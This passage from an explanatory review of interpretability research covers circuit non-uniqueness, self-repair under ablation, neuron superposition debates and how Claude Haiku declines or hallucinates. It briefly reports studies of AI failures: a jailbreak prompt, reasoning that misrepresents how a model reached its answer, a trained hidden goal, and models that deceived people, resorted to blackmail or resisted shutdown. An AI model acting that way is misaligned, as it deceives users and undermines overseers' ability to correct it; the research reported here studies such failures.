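The two circuits share only 96 edges, or 4.1 per cent of the edges that appear in either. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. The same search found pairs of accurate circuits for several grammar tasks and for completing docstrings, with overlaps of 5 to 11 per cent. Across 20 searches on the name task, the circuits were right 99.6 per cent of the time on average, but only 11 edges appeared in every circuit.

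Chen and colleagues attribute this to the number of possible combinations. Each edge adds a little to the score of the right answer, and very different selections of edges can add up to nearly the same total. If 20 edges each add one point and the model needs ten points to prefer "Mary", any ten of them are enough, which allows 184,756 different circuits of ten edges. Chen and colleagues' proof that such alternatives exist relies on simplifying assumptions, including that the model has no normalisation.

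So a circuit that can do a task by itself is not necessarily "the" mechanism. Chen and colleagues' own figures cast doubt on their further claim that the alternative circuits are all active when the model runs normally. Removing circuit A leaves 1,193 of circuit B's 1,289 edges in place, yet the model does no better than guessing. Circuit B must therefore depend on the edges it shares with circuit A, or work only when the rest of the model is switched off. The researchers measured circuit B's accuracy with every other edge set to zero, a state the model is never in during normal use.

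The same doubt applies to their smallest circuit, which has three edges: from the embeddings to the first MLP, from that MLP to the values of one attention head in layer 10, and from that head to the output. The circuit picks the right name 86.7 per cent of the time. But nothing feeds the head's queries or keys, so the head should attend equally to every token. The circuit may just respond to how often each name occurs, since "John" appears twice. That would be quite different from a mechanism in which name-mover heads attend selectively to "Mary", even though both give the same answer.

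The number of alternatives also depends on how much of the model's output a circuit has to reproduce. With another search method, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6.4 per cent when they only had to choose the right name, and by 34 per cent when they had to match GPT-2's probabilities for its whole vocabulary.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) found similar alternatives among neurons in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The models answered questions that took two steps, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Yavuz copied the activity of 12 selected neurons from a question about the intermediate step, whose answer is "France", into the two-step question. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer to the final one, which never happened with 12 random neurons.

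Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets that shared no neurons each changed the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's confidence in its answer had been lower, but in only 4 of the 13 where it had been higher. Yavuz chose the cutoff between lower and higher confidence after seeing some of the results, so the finding is tentative, but it makes sense that more groups of neurons can change an answer that was already close.

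### When other components compensate

Components other than GPT-2 Small's backup heads also compensate for damage. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) disabled one attention layer of a language model and found that another layer partly made up for it. They also found late MLPs that normally lower the score of the model's most likely next token.

Suppose a model scores "Mary" 3.5 points higher than "John", and a researcher removes the attention head that contributes most to that gap. The figure is invented.

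| Component | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Main head | 3.0 | 0 |
| Backup heads | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Heads that oppose the answer | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| Everything else | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Total | 3.5 | 2.5 |

The score falls by only 1 point, although the main head contributed 3. The backup heads make up 1.2 points of the difference, and the weaker opposition makes up the other 0.8. Someone who looked only at the totals would think the main head was a third as important as it was.

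Real models show both kinds of compensation. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that Pythia-1B partly compensates for the loss of many of its later heads. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), researchers removed ten heads from GPT-2 XL, and the remaining components compensated for 0.97 points of the resulting loss. Components that contributed more to the right answer accounted for 0.51 of those points, and heads that suppressed it less presumably accounted for most of the rest.

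Backup heads are also easy to overlook. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removed GPT-2 Small's heads one at a time and ranked them by the effect. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head only 60 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent is chance. Ranking the heads by how much their effect grew after the main name movers were removed raised the figure to 94 per cent.

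*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) disputes that this is repair. In the table, the opposing heads may subtract less because there is less to oppose. If so, they would also subtract less in an undamaged model, on any sentence where the main head contributed little. On the name task, seven heads followed the predicted pattern, and all seven oppose the answer. If this explanation is right, an account of the task should include those heads as part of the model's normal operation.

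Ablation can also mislead in the other direction. In another experiment, Yavuz set 12 neurons to zero while a model answered questions about capital cities, and the model's preference for the right answer fell by 27 per cent. Giving the neurons the values they had on other capital questions instead made almost no difference, because those values were nearly the same on every question. The model needed the neurons, but there was no sign that they carried information about any particular city.

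### Does the circuit change with the input?

Franco and colleagues had already found that the circuits GPT-2 Small uses to complete a name depend on which name comes first. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10 per cent of components with the largest estimated effect on the answer. They defined the task's circuit as the components selected in at least half of the examples.

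When researchers counted whole attention heads and MLPs, the circuits hardly changed from one example to the next. In the median case, the task's circuit covered 88.6 per cent of an example's own circuit. But the circuits hardly changed from one task to another either. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit, or 5.4 points more with a different search method. The circuits consisted largely of the same MLPs, so researchers can learn little from them about how a model does any one task.

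Single neurons gave the opposite result. Removing a task's own neurons did far more damage than removing another task's, but the task's circuit covered only about 4 per cent of an example's neurons. An explanation based on single neurons may therefore fit one question well and another badly.

The search method affected which circuits were found more than the task did. Two methods applied to the same task found component circuits that overlapped by 23 per cent, while one of those methods applied to two different tasks found circuits that overlapped by 56 per cent.

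### Training the same model again

Developers start training from random weights, so two models with the same design and data do not end up with the same weights. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, tested whether such models end up with the same attention heads. They trained 26 designs of small language model, with 50 training runs for each design that had 2, 4 or 8 layers and five for each 12-layer design, which is the size of GPT-2 Small.

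For each attention head, the researchers searched the same layer of each retrained model for the head with the most similar attention patterns on a set of prompts. They measured similarity by the cosine, which is 1 for identical patterns. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity was about 1.0 in layer 1 but only about 0.70 in layer 5. Heads in the middle layers were the least stable in most of the deeper designs. Stability also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, and even 50 tokens is very short compared with a computer program or a video.

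This measure can make heads look more alike than they are. A head with weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50 on three tokens and one with weights of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 put the most weight on different tokens, yet their cosine similarity is 0.83. The measure also ignores what the heads copy. A low score is ambiguous too, because a retrained model might split the same job among several heads.

Unstable heads tended to matter more in later layers, although the correlations were weak. Training with AdamW, a common method that keeps the weights from growing too large, made heads in the deeper models considerably more stable without making predictions noticeably worse.

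The residual stream was more similar between retrained models than the attention heads were, but Bali and colleagues measured the two differently, so the size of the gap is uncertain. If the gap is real, explanations of what a model represents should carry over to a retrained model better than explanations that name particular heads. T-Tech's results fit this idea, since it found character-count curves in several open models, but in different layers.

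### Pythia and Qwen2.5

Researchers often assume that larger models spread each task over more components. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that the design of the attention heads matters more than size. In the Pythia models, every head has its own queries, keys and values. The Qwen2.5 models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values. If a layer has h heads and n sets of keys and values, each set serves r = h/n heads. Head i, counting from 0, then computes

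softmax(QᵢK_gᵀ/√d)V_g, where g is i/r rounded down

Each layer of Qwen2.5-7B has 28 attention heads and four sets of keys and values, so heads 0 to 6 share one set, heads 7 to 13 share another, and so on. The seven heads in a group can still attend to different tokens because their queries differ, but they all use the same values. Developers use this design to reduce the number of keys and values the model has to keep in memory while generating text.

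Venkatesh removed heads one at a time, starting with the most important, and counted how many removals it took to cut a model's performance by 80 per cent.

| Model | Completing a name | Continuing repeated tokens | Recalling facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | over 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
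| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

(Pythia-160M could not do the repeated-token task to begin with. For factual recall in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the paper's text gives eight removals instead of one.)

The table uses facts that every model in the family could recall. When Venkatesh tested each model on all the facts it could recall, the number of removals needed for Pythia-6.9B fell from 93 to four, and different heads mattered most. The most important heads in Qwen2.5 stayed the same.

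The difference between the families is large, but grouped-query attention may not be the cause. As Venkatesh acknowledges, the families also differ in training data, training procedure and the software that cuts text into tokens. The prompts for factual recall differed too, with Pythia completing sentences and Qwen2.5 answering questions. A proper test would require training models that differ only in whether they use grouped-query attention.

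The counts may not be comparable either. Disabling one shared set of keys and values disrupts every head that uses it, so one removal in Qwen2.5-7B could disrupt as many heads as seven removals in Pythia. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the decisive head was in the first layer for both names and facts. Every later layer depends on the first, so removing that head may damage the model in general. Venkatesh's control, removing a random head from a middle layer, doesn't rule this out. Replacing the first-layer head's output with its output on another sentence would be a better test, as Yavuz's experiment with capital cities suggests.

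Further training can also change how a model does a task. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) compares two 7-billion-parameter models before and after developers retrained them to fill in hidden tokens in any order instead of writing from left to right. On the name task, the 1,000 edges with the largest estimated effect before and after retraining overlapped by 19 per cent for one model and 9 per cent for the other. On a puzzle that requires combining given numbers to reach a target, the overlap was 1 and 3 per cent, and the average position of the important components moved from about layer 17 to layer 5.

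Prakash and colleagues had found that training Llama-7B on arithmetic preserved its circuit for tracking objects, so the effect seems to depend on both the task and the kind of training. Kong and colleagues caution that 1,000 edges are not a complete circuit.

### One algorithm in different circuits

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that circuits with different edges can use the same method. They studied 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The models read five words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and had to predict the target. The researchers varied only how common the words were in the training data. For each model, they ran the circuit search three times for each of four frequency ranges and a mixture.

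In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for different frequency ranges overlapped by 37 per cent on average. Most of the variation came from the search, because repeated searches on the same range produced circuits that overlapped by only 39 per cent.

Makou and colleagues then tested whether the circuits also worked differently. If edges that appeared for only one range served a special method, they should help mainly with words from that range. In Pythia-1.4B, adding them to the edges that all the circuits shared raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own range and 73 points on the others. In every model except the smallest, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough to achieve almost full performance. These edges included the usual pair of previous-token and induction heads.

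The researchers also copied the residual stream at the last token from a text with words of one frequency into a text with words of a different frequency. In the four larger models, the output switched to the first text's target at least 94 per cent of the time. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because by the later layers the stream may already contain the answer, regardless of how the model found it.

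A test that finds no difference is convincing only if it can detect a real one. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on a task in which a cue indicated whether to copy from the text or give a memorised answer. In six of these models, copying and recall relied on different components, and the same analysis detected this.

They also found a flaw in how researchers commonly measure faithfulness. Many studies keep all of a chosen component's outgoing connections, including ones the search rejected. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised the accuracy of the shared edges by 85 percentage points over keeping only those edges.

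Makou and colleagues make a good case for their explanation of how a language model copies a word, one of the simplest things it does. Researchers could run a similar test on name completion. At the step where each circuit is supposed to detect the repeated name, they would change which name the model treats as repeated and check whether its answer switches. Chen and colleagues' three-edge circuit would probably fail this test, because it has no separate step that detects a repeated name.

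## Can the parts of a large network be read one by one?

The accounts of how Haiku breaks lines and adds numbers rely on features, which researchers had to extract with auxiliary networks. That step would be unnecessary if the model's own MLP neurons were readable. Most researchers had given up on reading neurons by about 2023, but in late 2026 one of the people who had helped persuade them argued that giving up had been a mistake.

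### Three features in two neurons

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, recounts about a decade of evidence that neurons are hard to interpret one by one. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found that single neurons in image models were no easier to interpret than random mixtures of neurons. In 2020, Geva and colleagues found that neurons in a small language model each responded to an average of 3.6 recognisable patterns.

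Superposition, in which concepts overlap across neurons, became the leading explanation. If each neuron in a 1,000-neuron network represented only its own concept, the network could represent at most 1,000 concepts. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* points out that many of these would be details such as a dog's face. With overlapping concepts, the network could represent many more.

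Suppose a network has two neurons but has to represent three features, for cats, cars and snow. It can represent them as three directions, 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for cats, (−0.5, 0.87) for cars and (−0.5, −0.87) for snow. To read a feature, a later layer takes the dot product of the two neurons' activity with that feature's direction.

| Present in the input | Neurons 1 and 2 | Cat reading | Car reading | Snow reading |
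|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Car | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Cat and car | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Cat, car and snow | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the later layer ignores negative readings, it reads any single feature perfectly. When two features occur together, each is read at half strength, and when all three do, they cancel out. This works well if the features rarely occur together. If each is present in 1 per cent of inputs, independently of the others, only about 1 per cent of the inputs that contain any of them contain more than one.

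This makes individual neurons hard to interpret. Neuron 1 is at −0.5 for both cars and snow, which are unrelated. They share the neuron only because of how their directions happen to lie, so studying neuron 1 more closely would not reveal a connection.

A neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition. Two features in the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) don't interfere, yet neuron 1 responds equally to both. So polysemantic neurons don't prove that a network represents more features than it has neurons.

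### Learned features have problems of their own

In the toy network, a sparse autoencoder could find all three features, because it can list more directions than the network has neurons. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of a real network, the image network in which Olah and colleagues had found curve-detecting neurons. Those neurons left gaps in the set of curves, and the autoencoders found additional curve detectors that filled some of them. The autoencoders also separated some polysemantic neurons into features that were easier to interpret.

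But an autoencoder can score well even when the network it is trained on has learned nothing. Researchers trained autoencoders on transformers whose weights were still random, and the usual overall scores often failed to distinguish them from autoencoders trained on trained models. One possible reason is that the input already has structure, which a random network largely preserves. For example, a random network turns the token "cat" into different numbers from the token "dog", so an autoencoder can still find a direction for "cat", and a person can label it correctly even though the label describes only the text and not any computation the network learned.

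Autoencoders should not be discarded, because some of the features they find in trained models clearly come from learned computation. But a high interpretability score, whether for features or for neurons, needs to be compared with the score for a network that has no learned computation to explain.

### The cat-and-car neuron

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Nick Cammarata, proposes going back to neurons. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. He works at Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools, and published the essay on its website on 15 October 2026. He had worked with Olah on InceptionV1 and later started a project at OpenAI that used language models to describe neurons.

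The best-known polysemantic neuron, in InceptionV1, responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Cammarata looked again for what the images that activate it have in common, and now calls it a V-shape neuron because a cat's pointed face and a car seen from an angle both have that outline. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also responds to foxes and pool tables, but not to a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These further cases matter more than the original two, since people can find some resemblance between almost any pair of objects. A 30 October revision, reported in Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature.

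Cammarata also reconsiders the circuit that first introduced superposition to many researchers. In it, InceptionV1 appeared to spread a clean car feature across several dog neurons in the next layer to store it for later use. He says that no later neuron uses that combination, so the network wasn't storing anything, and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind. This weakens a famous example, but it is less informative about how common superposition is, because many researchers stopped looking for such circuits once they switched to autoencoders.

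Cammarata's retraining experiment is better evidence. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. He trained versions of the same size on the same data, but with later architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's neurons in these versions were easy to interpret. If the old neurons had been confusing because the network had too few of them, the new ones should have been confusing too.

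He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Cammarata says that the neurons in a smaller network covered broader categories, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network had several for particular kinds. Under superposition, a smaller network should instead put more unrelated things into the same neuron. He judged for himself what was easy to interpret, though readers can browse the neurons. Image classification may also be a favourable case, since a language model has to deal with far more concepts.

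Cammarata attributes the confusion in InceptionV1 mostly to its late layers, but Gorton found curve detectors that were missing from the neurons of its early layers.

### How a neuron gets from "iy" to "do it yourself"

Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that responds to one thing starts responding to something related, then to something related to that. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but the first and last items look unrelated to someone who sees only the finished neuron.

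He thinks other mixtures come from poor tools. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to respond to several unrelated things because the software looked only at the preceding text, but the neuron was often active because "boat" was about to come next. Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, quotes another of Cammarata's examples, a neuron that responded to "pr", to web addresses in Base64 (a code that turns data into letters and digits) and to some Bengali. The decoded addresses contained "pr" words, and translating the Bengali revealed the same connection.

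The essay's most quoted figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. The audit counted neuron poles, the positive and negative sides of each neuron. Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and that about 7 per cent have two related jobs. Only about 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. OpenAI's 2023 project found about 1.7 per cent of neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable by its most generous measure.

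These two figures are not comparable, as Mowshowitz also notes, because the models and the criteria both changed. Cammarata has also gone back to GPT-2 XL with newer tools, and Hindustan Times reports that he found one main meaning for about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons. The sampling error is only about four percentage points, so most of the increase from 1.7 per cent must come from better tools, a more generous criterion or both, rather than from better models. The figures don't show how much each contributed.

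The criterion makes a big difference. In a footnote, Cammarata says the share depends on how much weak activity one includes and what one considers "one thing". At lower strengths, for instance, the Titanic neuron also responds to voyages in general and to steam engines. Counting a neuron's positive and negative poles separately also helps. Neuron 2 in the toy network signals cars when positive and snow when negative, so it would count as two clean poles.

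According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects that Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of his examples still look polysemantic. Cammarata in a sense answers this in advance when he writes that why things share a neuron matters much more than whether they count as one. If they share it because of generalization, neurons are sensible to study, even those with several branches. That seems right as a claim about learning. But to predict when the neuron will be active, one still has to know every branch, and "do it yourself" is hard to guess from "iy".

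### What the companion study measured

The essay gives estimates but few methods. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published tests on 10 November in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. All five authors, including Cammarata, work at Goodfire. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them.

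Neurons in this model differ slightly from the ones described earlier. Each neuron multiplies two readings of the residual stream h:

a = SiLU(g·h) × (u·h), where SiLU(x) = x/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The first reading, the gate, mostly determines whether the neuron is active, because SiLU leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and shrinks negative ones almost to zero. The second reading can be positive or negative, which is why the neuron has two poles. Readings of 2 and −3 give an activation of about −5.3, while readings of −2 and −3 give only about 0.7. The neuron then adds its activation times a fixed vector to the stream, so the two poles change the stream in opposite directions.

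#### Removing weak activations

In each pass, Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2 per cent of the experts' neuron activations. The model's loss, its average error in predicting text, rose by 2.9 per cent. So the model seems to rely mainly on a small share of the neurons to process any one token, with different neurons for different tokens.

The removed 92.2 per cent were the weakest activations, so removing them should do less damage than removing the same number at random. Even so, the result wasn't guaranteed. If the activations had followed a bell curve, the weakest 92.2 per cent would have held more than 60 per cent of the total squared activity. However, average loss can hide damage because many tokens are easy to predict. The study includes a section on restoring reasoning with "double-negative" activations, presumably cases like the 0.7 above, where both readings are negative.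 This suggests that some weak activations matter more for reasoning than the average loss shows.

#### Describing a neuron's roles

A neuron can respond to varied texts and still do the same thing in all of them. Tigges and colleagues therefore traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later ones used its output, then grouped similar cases into modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. One Colorado neuron, for example, also has a rare mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. They found that neurons have most of their influence in the top and bottom 3 per cent of their activity, and they claim to explain mainly this range.

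AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron by running experiments on it. Another language model used the descriptions in several tests.

The simplest test was to predict from a neuron's description whether it would fire in a given passage, and these predictions were 95 per cent accurate when the comparison was random text. Random text makes the test easy. Few random passages mention Colorado, so the description "Colorado" is enough to tell most of them from passages that activate a Colorado neuron. Passages about Utah or Denver would better test how precisely the description matches what activates the neuron. Even 95 per cent accuracy can produce mostly false alarms when a neuron rarely fires. If a neuron fires in 100 of 100,000 passages, and the predictions are 95 per cent accurate both for those passages and for the rest, they find 95 of the 100 but also raise 4,995 false alarms,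 so fewer than 2 per cent of the positive predictions are correct.

Simulation is harder because it requires using the description to predict how strongly the neuron activates on every token. The researchers switched off a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and then filled in simulated activations for the range where the neuron is strongly active. This undid 73 per cent of the damage that could be undone in this test. For example, if switching off a neuron does 10 units of damage and even ideal values could undo only 8, a simulation that undoes 5.8 scores 73 per cent, although it has undone only 58 per cent of the total damage.

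This test is the most convincing of the three because a vague label would give poor values, and the test measures the model's own behaviour. But it replaces one neuron while all the others keep working normally. If researchers replaced thousands of neurons at once, the errors could accumulate, as happened when Kamath and colleagues tried to replace whole attention layers.

In the remaining test, which worked in the opposite direction, the language model used the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. This shows that the descriptions capture well what activates a neuron most strongly, but a description that left out the tornadoes would pass just as easily.

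Szegedy's 2013 finding suggests also comparing single neurons with random mixtures of neurons. If the mixtures could be described just as well, single neurons would not be special. Tigges and colleagues included random directions as a baseline in their analysis of roles, but their abstract gives the figures of 95 and 73 per cent without such a comparison.

### Looking at what a neuron adds

Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, reached a view similar to Goodfire's by a different method. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published on 23 November, they used the Jacobian lens to find which words a neuron's fixed output vector makes more likely.

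One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds both to text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to text about the author of the Gospel of John. In both cases, it makes the model more likely to output "John". An automatic description based on the texts that activate the neuron did not mention the name. As with the V shape, finding the connection requires looking in the right place, which here is the neuron's output.

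Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning in most layers. Facts were still spread out, since researchers usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented something related to the fact.

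The 1 per cent figure concerns what a neuron adds at a given moment, not the share of neurons that are polysemantic. The lens works only for content that corresponds to words, so it could miss the role of a neuron that helps a model keep count of the characters in a line.

In a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods. So neurons contain information that can be used without extra training.

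### The dispute

The essay's first readers disagreed strongly about its importance. Mowshowitz quotes Dean W. Ball of OpenAI, who thought the day it was published might be among the most important in the history of deep learning. Many interpretability researchers were calmer. Mowshowitz also quotes Evžen Wybitul, who named Leo Gao among those who thought the essay was "fine" but didn't include any argument from Gao.

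Others were more critical. Christopher Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that did not make the underlying problems easier, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda found the work interesting but saw no significant change overall.

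These reactions came before the companion study. Potts's description fits the audit of Qwen3-32B better than it fits the later tests, which measure the effects of specific changes. Hilton's figure does not contradict Cammarata's 90 per cent, because knowing a neuron's main function is a small part of knowing how the model works. But *Media Monitor* doesn't say how Hilton arrived at the figure, so it is best read as "almost nothing".

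Cammarata conceded to MIT Technology Review that some people had taken his claims too far, that the news was not a full solution, and that it remained unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

Goodfire stands to benefit commercially if models turn out to be readable. Investors valued the company at $1.25 billion in February 2026, according to IBTimes UK. The essay has not been peer reviewed, and Goodfire's own staff ran the essay's audits and the companion study's tests. Shone and Dunlap's posts offer some outside support, but they did not repeat either set of measurements.

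### From readable neurons to an explained capability

Researchers would still lack much of what they need to explain a capability even if Cammarata is right and they soon have an accurate description of every neuron in a large model.

Neurons are part of the MLPs, so descriptions of neurons would leave out attention. For line breaking in Haiku, a list of neurons might include one for "the line is nearly full" but not the comparison by attention heads that activates it. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, expects that no single tool will be enough. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, he says MLPs are already fairly tractable but expects attention to need a different method that splits up the model's weights.

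Studying neurons one by one also misses what they do in combination. Goodfire's *The world inside neural networks* describes evidence that models store the days of the week on a circle. Suppose a model used just two neurons as the coordinates, with Monday at (1, 0). Neuron 1 would be strongest on Monday and fairly strong on Tuesday and Sunday. Neuron 2 would be strongest on Wednesday. Both descriptions would be accurate, but the model would find the day three days later by rotating the point 154 degrees around the circle, and nobody could discover that rotation by studying either neuron alone. The small network that learned clock arithmetic with waves is a real example of the same problem.

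Nanda worries about combinations of neurons for safety reasons. He told Hindustan Times that a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active alongside one for socks. The example is deliberately absurd, but such cases are hard to rule out by inspection. If a model uses 100,000 neurons on a token and 7.8 per cent of them matter, there are 7,800 neurons and about 30 million pairs to check.

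Most pairs presumably do nothing special, and researchers can follow the connections between neurons, as Tigges and colleagues did in two case studies of how the model separates different meanings. Going from such cases to a whole capability is harder. Li and Subramani found that different examples of the same task depend mostly on different neurons. Even with perfect labels, an explanation of one sum might be a list of readable neurons that does little to explain the next sum. Researchers would still have to find the method behind the different lists, as Makou and colleagues tried to do for copying a word.

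Cammarata expects this to get easier. He compares interpretability to a jigsaw puzzle, where each piece placed limits where the others can go, and thinks that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts people care about. He calls the strongest version of this claim highly speculative. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from decomposing whole models as its main goal, but his reasons concern urgent safety work rather than any conclusion about neurons.

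Researchers could test the jigsaw claim by describing most of the neurons in one layer, hiding the rest, and trying to predict what a hidden neuron does from its connections to the others. If their predictions improved as they described more of the network, understanding would be accumulating as Cammarata expects. They could then use their descriptions to predict which wrong answer the model gives when they change several neurons at once. Results of this kind supported the account of line breaking.

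## Is more research done on failures than on successes, and why?

Most of the circuits that researchers have traced explain something a model does correctly, such as completing a name, breaking a line or copying a word. Some people still complain that interpretability research explains failures more than successes. Rough comparisons suggest they are only partly right, but nobody appears to have published a count of papers that would settle the question.

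Barez and colleagues divide research on circuits into capability circuit discovery and query-level circuit discovery. To find a capability circuit, researchers collect many examples of a task and look for a minimal set of components that reproduces the model's performance on them. This approach almost has to start from successes, because a model that fails at a task has no performance to reproduce. Barez and colleagues' examples include completing a name, comparing two numbers and learning from context, all of which models can do well. A query-level circuit shows how features led to the model's output on one input, whether that output is right or wrong.

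Lindsey and colleagues' research on Claude Haiku 3.5 is query-level work, and it also leans towards successes. Of its ten case studies, six concern something the model does as intended:

- answering two-step questions
- planning rhymes
- using the same features across languages
- adding numbers
- suggesting what to ask a patient next
- refusing harmful requests.

Three of the case studies are about failures: a prompt that tricks the model into starting a harmful answer, written reasoning that misrepresents how the model got its answer, and a hidden goal that researchers deliberately trained into a version of the model. The remaining case study, on invented facts, covers both failures and successes.

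Failures are more prominent in research with a practical purpose. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists the discovery that models plan ahead among recent achievements, but also several investigations of why models deceived people, resorted to blackmail or resisted being shut down. These failures are complicated behaviours of current models, whereas most of the explained successes are simple tasks. The complaint is therefore most accurate for the complex behaviour that people most want explained.

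### When Haiku answers and when it declines

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Models hallucinate partly because they first learn to predict text, and a plausible guess is often the best prediction. Lindsey and colleagues had Haiku continue the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" outside the usual conversation format. It wrote "Pickleball", although it had no information about anyone of that name. When they asked it in a conversation which sport he plays, it apologised and said it could not find a record of him, as its later training had taught it to do.

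The attribution graph for the apology contained a group of "can't answer" features. Features that are active in any conversation with a user activate this group directly, so Haiku declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names make it more likely to decline, and these also seem to be active by default whenever a name appears.

When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group, and Haiku answers "Basketball". To test this account, Lindsey and colleagues strengthened the "known answer" features on the question about Batkin, and Haiku named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Weakening the same features on the question about Jordan sometimes produced replies such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

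The same mechanism can produce a hallucination without intervention. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. Some of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. For Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, these features were inactive, and Haiku said it could not confidently name a paper.

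The table below illustrates this explanation with invented numbers. Haiku declines if the remaining push to decline is stronger than its best available answer.

| Question | Default push to decline | Suppressed by a familiar name | Remaining push | Best available answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan's sport | 5 | 5 | 0 | 4 | Right answer |
| Batkin's sport | 5 | 0 | 5 | 1 | Declines |
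| Karpathy's paper | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | Wrong answer |

The mechanism works for Jordan because Haiku usually has facts about people whose names are familiar. It fails for Karpathy because his name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. Explaining this error properly requires knowing how Haiku gets the question about Jordan right. An obvious repair would be to weaken the "known answer" features. Weakening them enough made Haiku decline the question about Karpathy, but weakening them for Jordan stopped it from answering correctly.

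The evidence for the account is good but incomplete. Most of the interventions worked as expected, but they had to be very strong compared with the features' normal activity. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan, although it should help if the account is right. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. They also studied only one hallucination of this kind in detail.

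### Seeing but not believing

Models that answer questions about images sometimes fail even when the answer is clearly visible. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) investigated whether the models in these cases had overlooked the relevant part of the image or had found it but not used it. The researchers used questions for which people had marked the part of the image that contains the answer, such as a line of text in a scanned document.

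In the later layers, the models attended much more to the marked area than to the rest of the image, even when they answered wrongly. Liu and colleagues call this "seeing but not believing". In one example, a model attended to the right place but associated the brand name "Logitech" with "nano receiver", probably because the two often occur together in training text.

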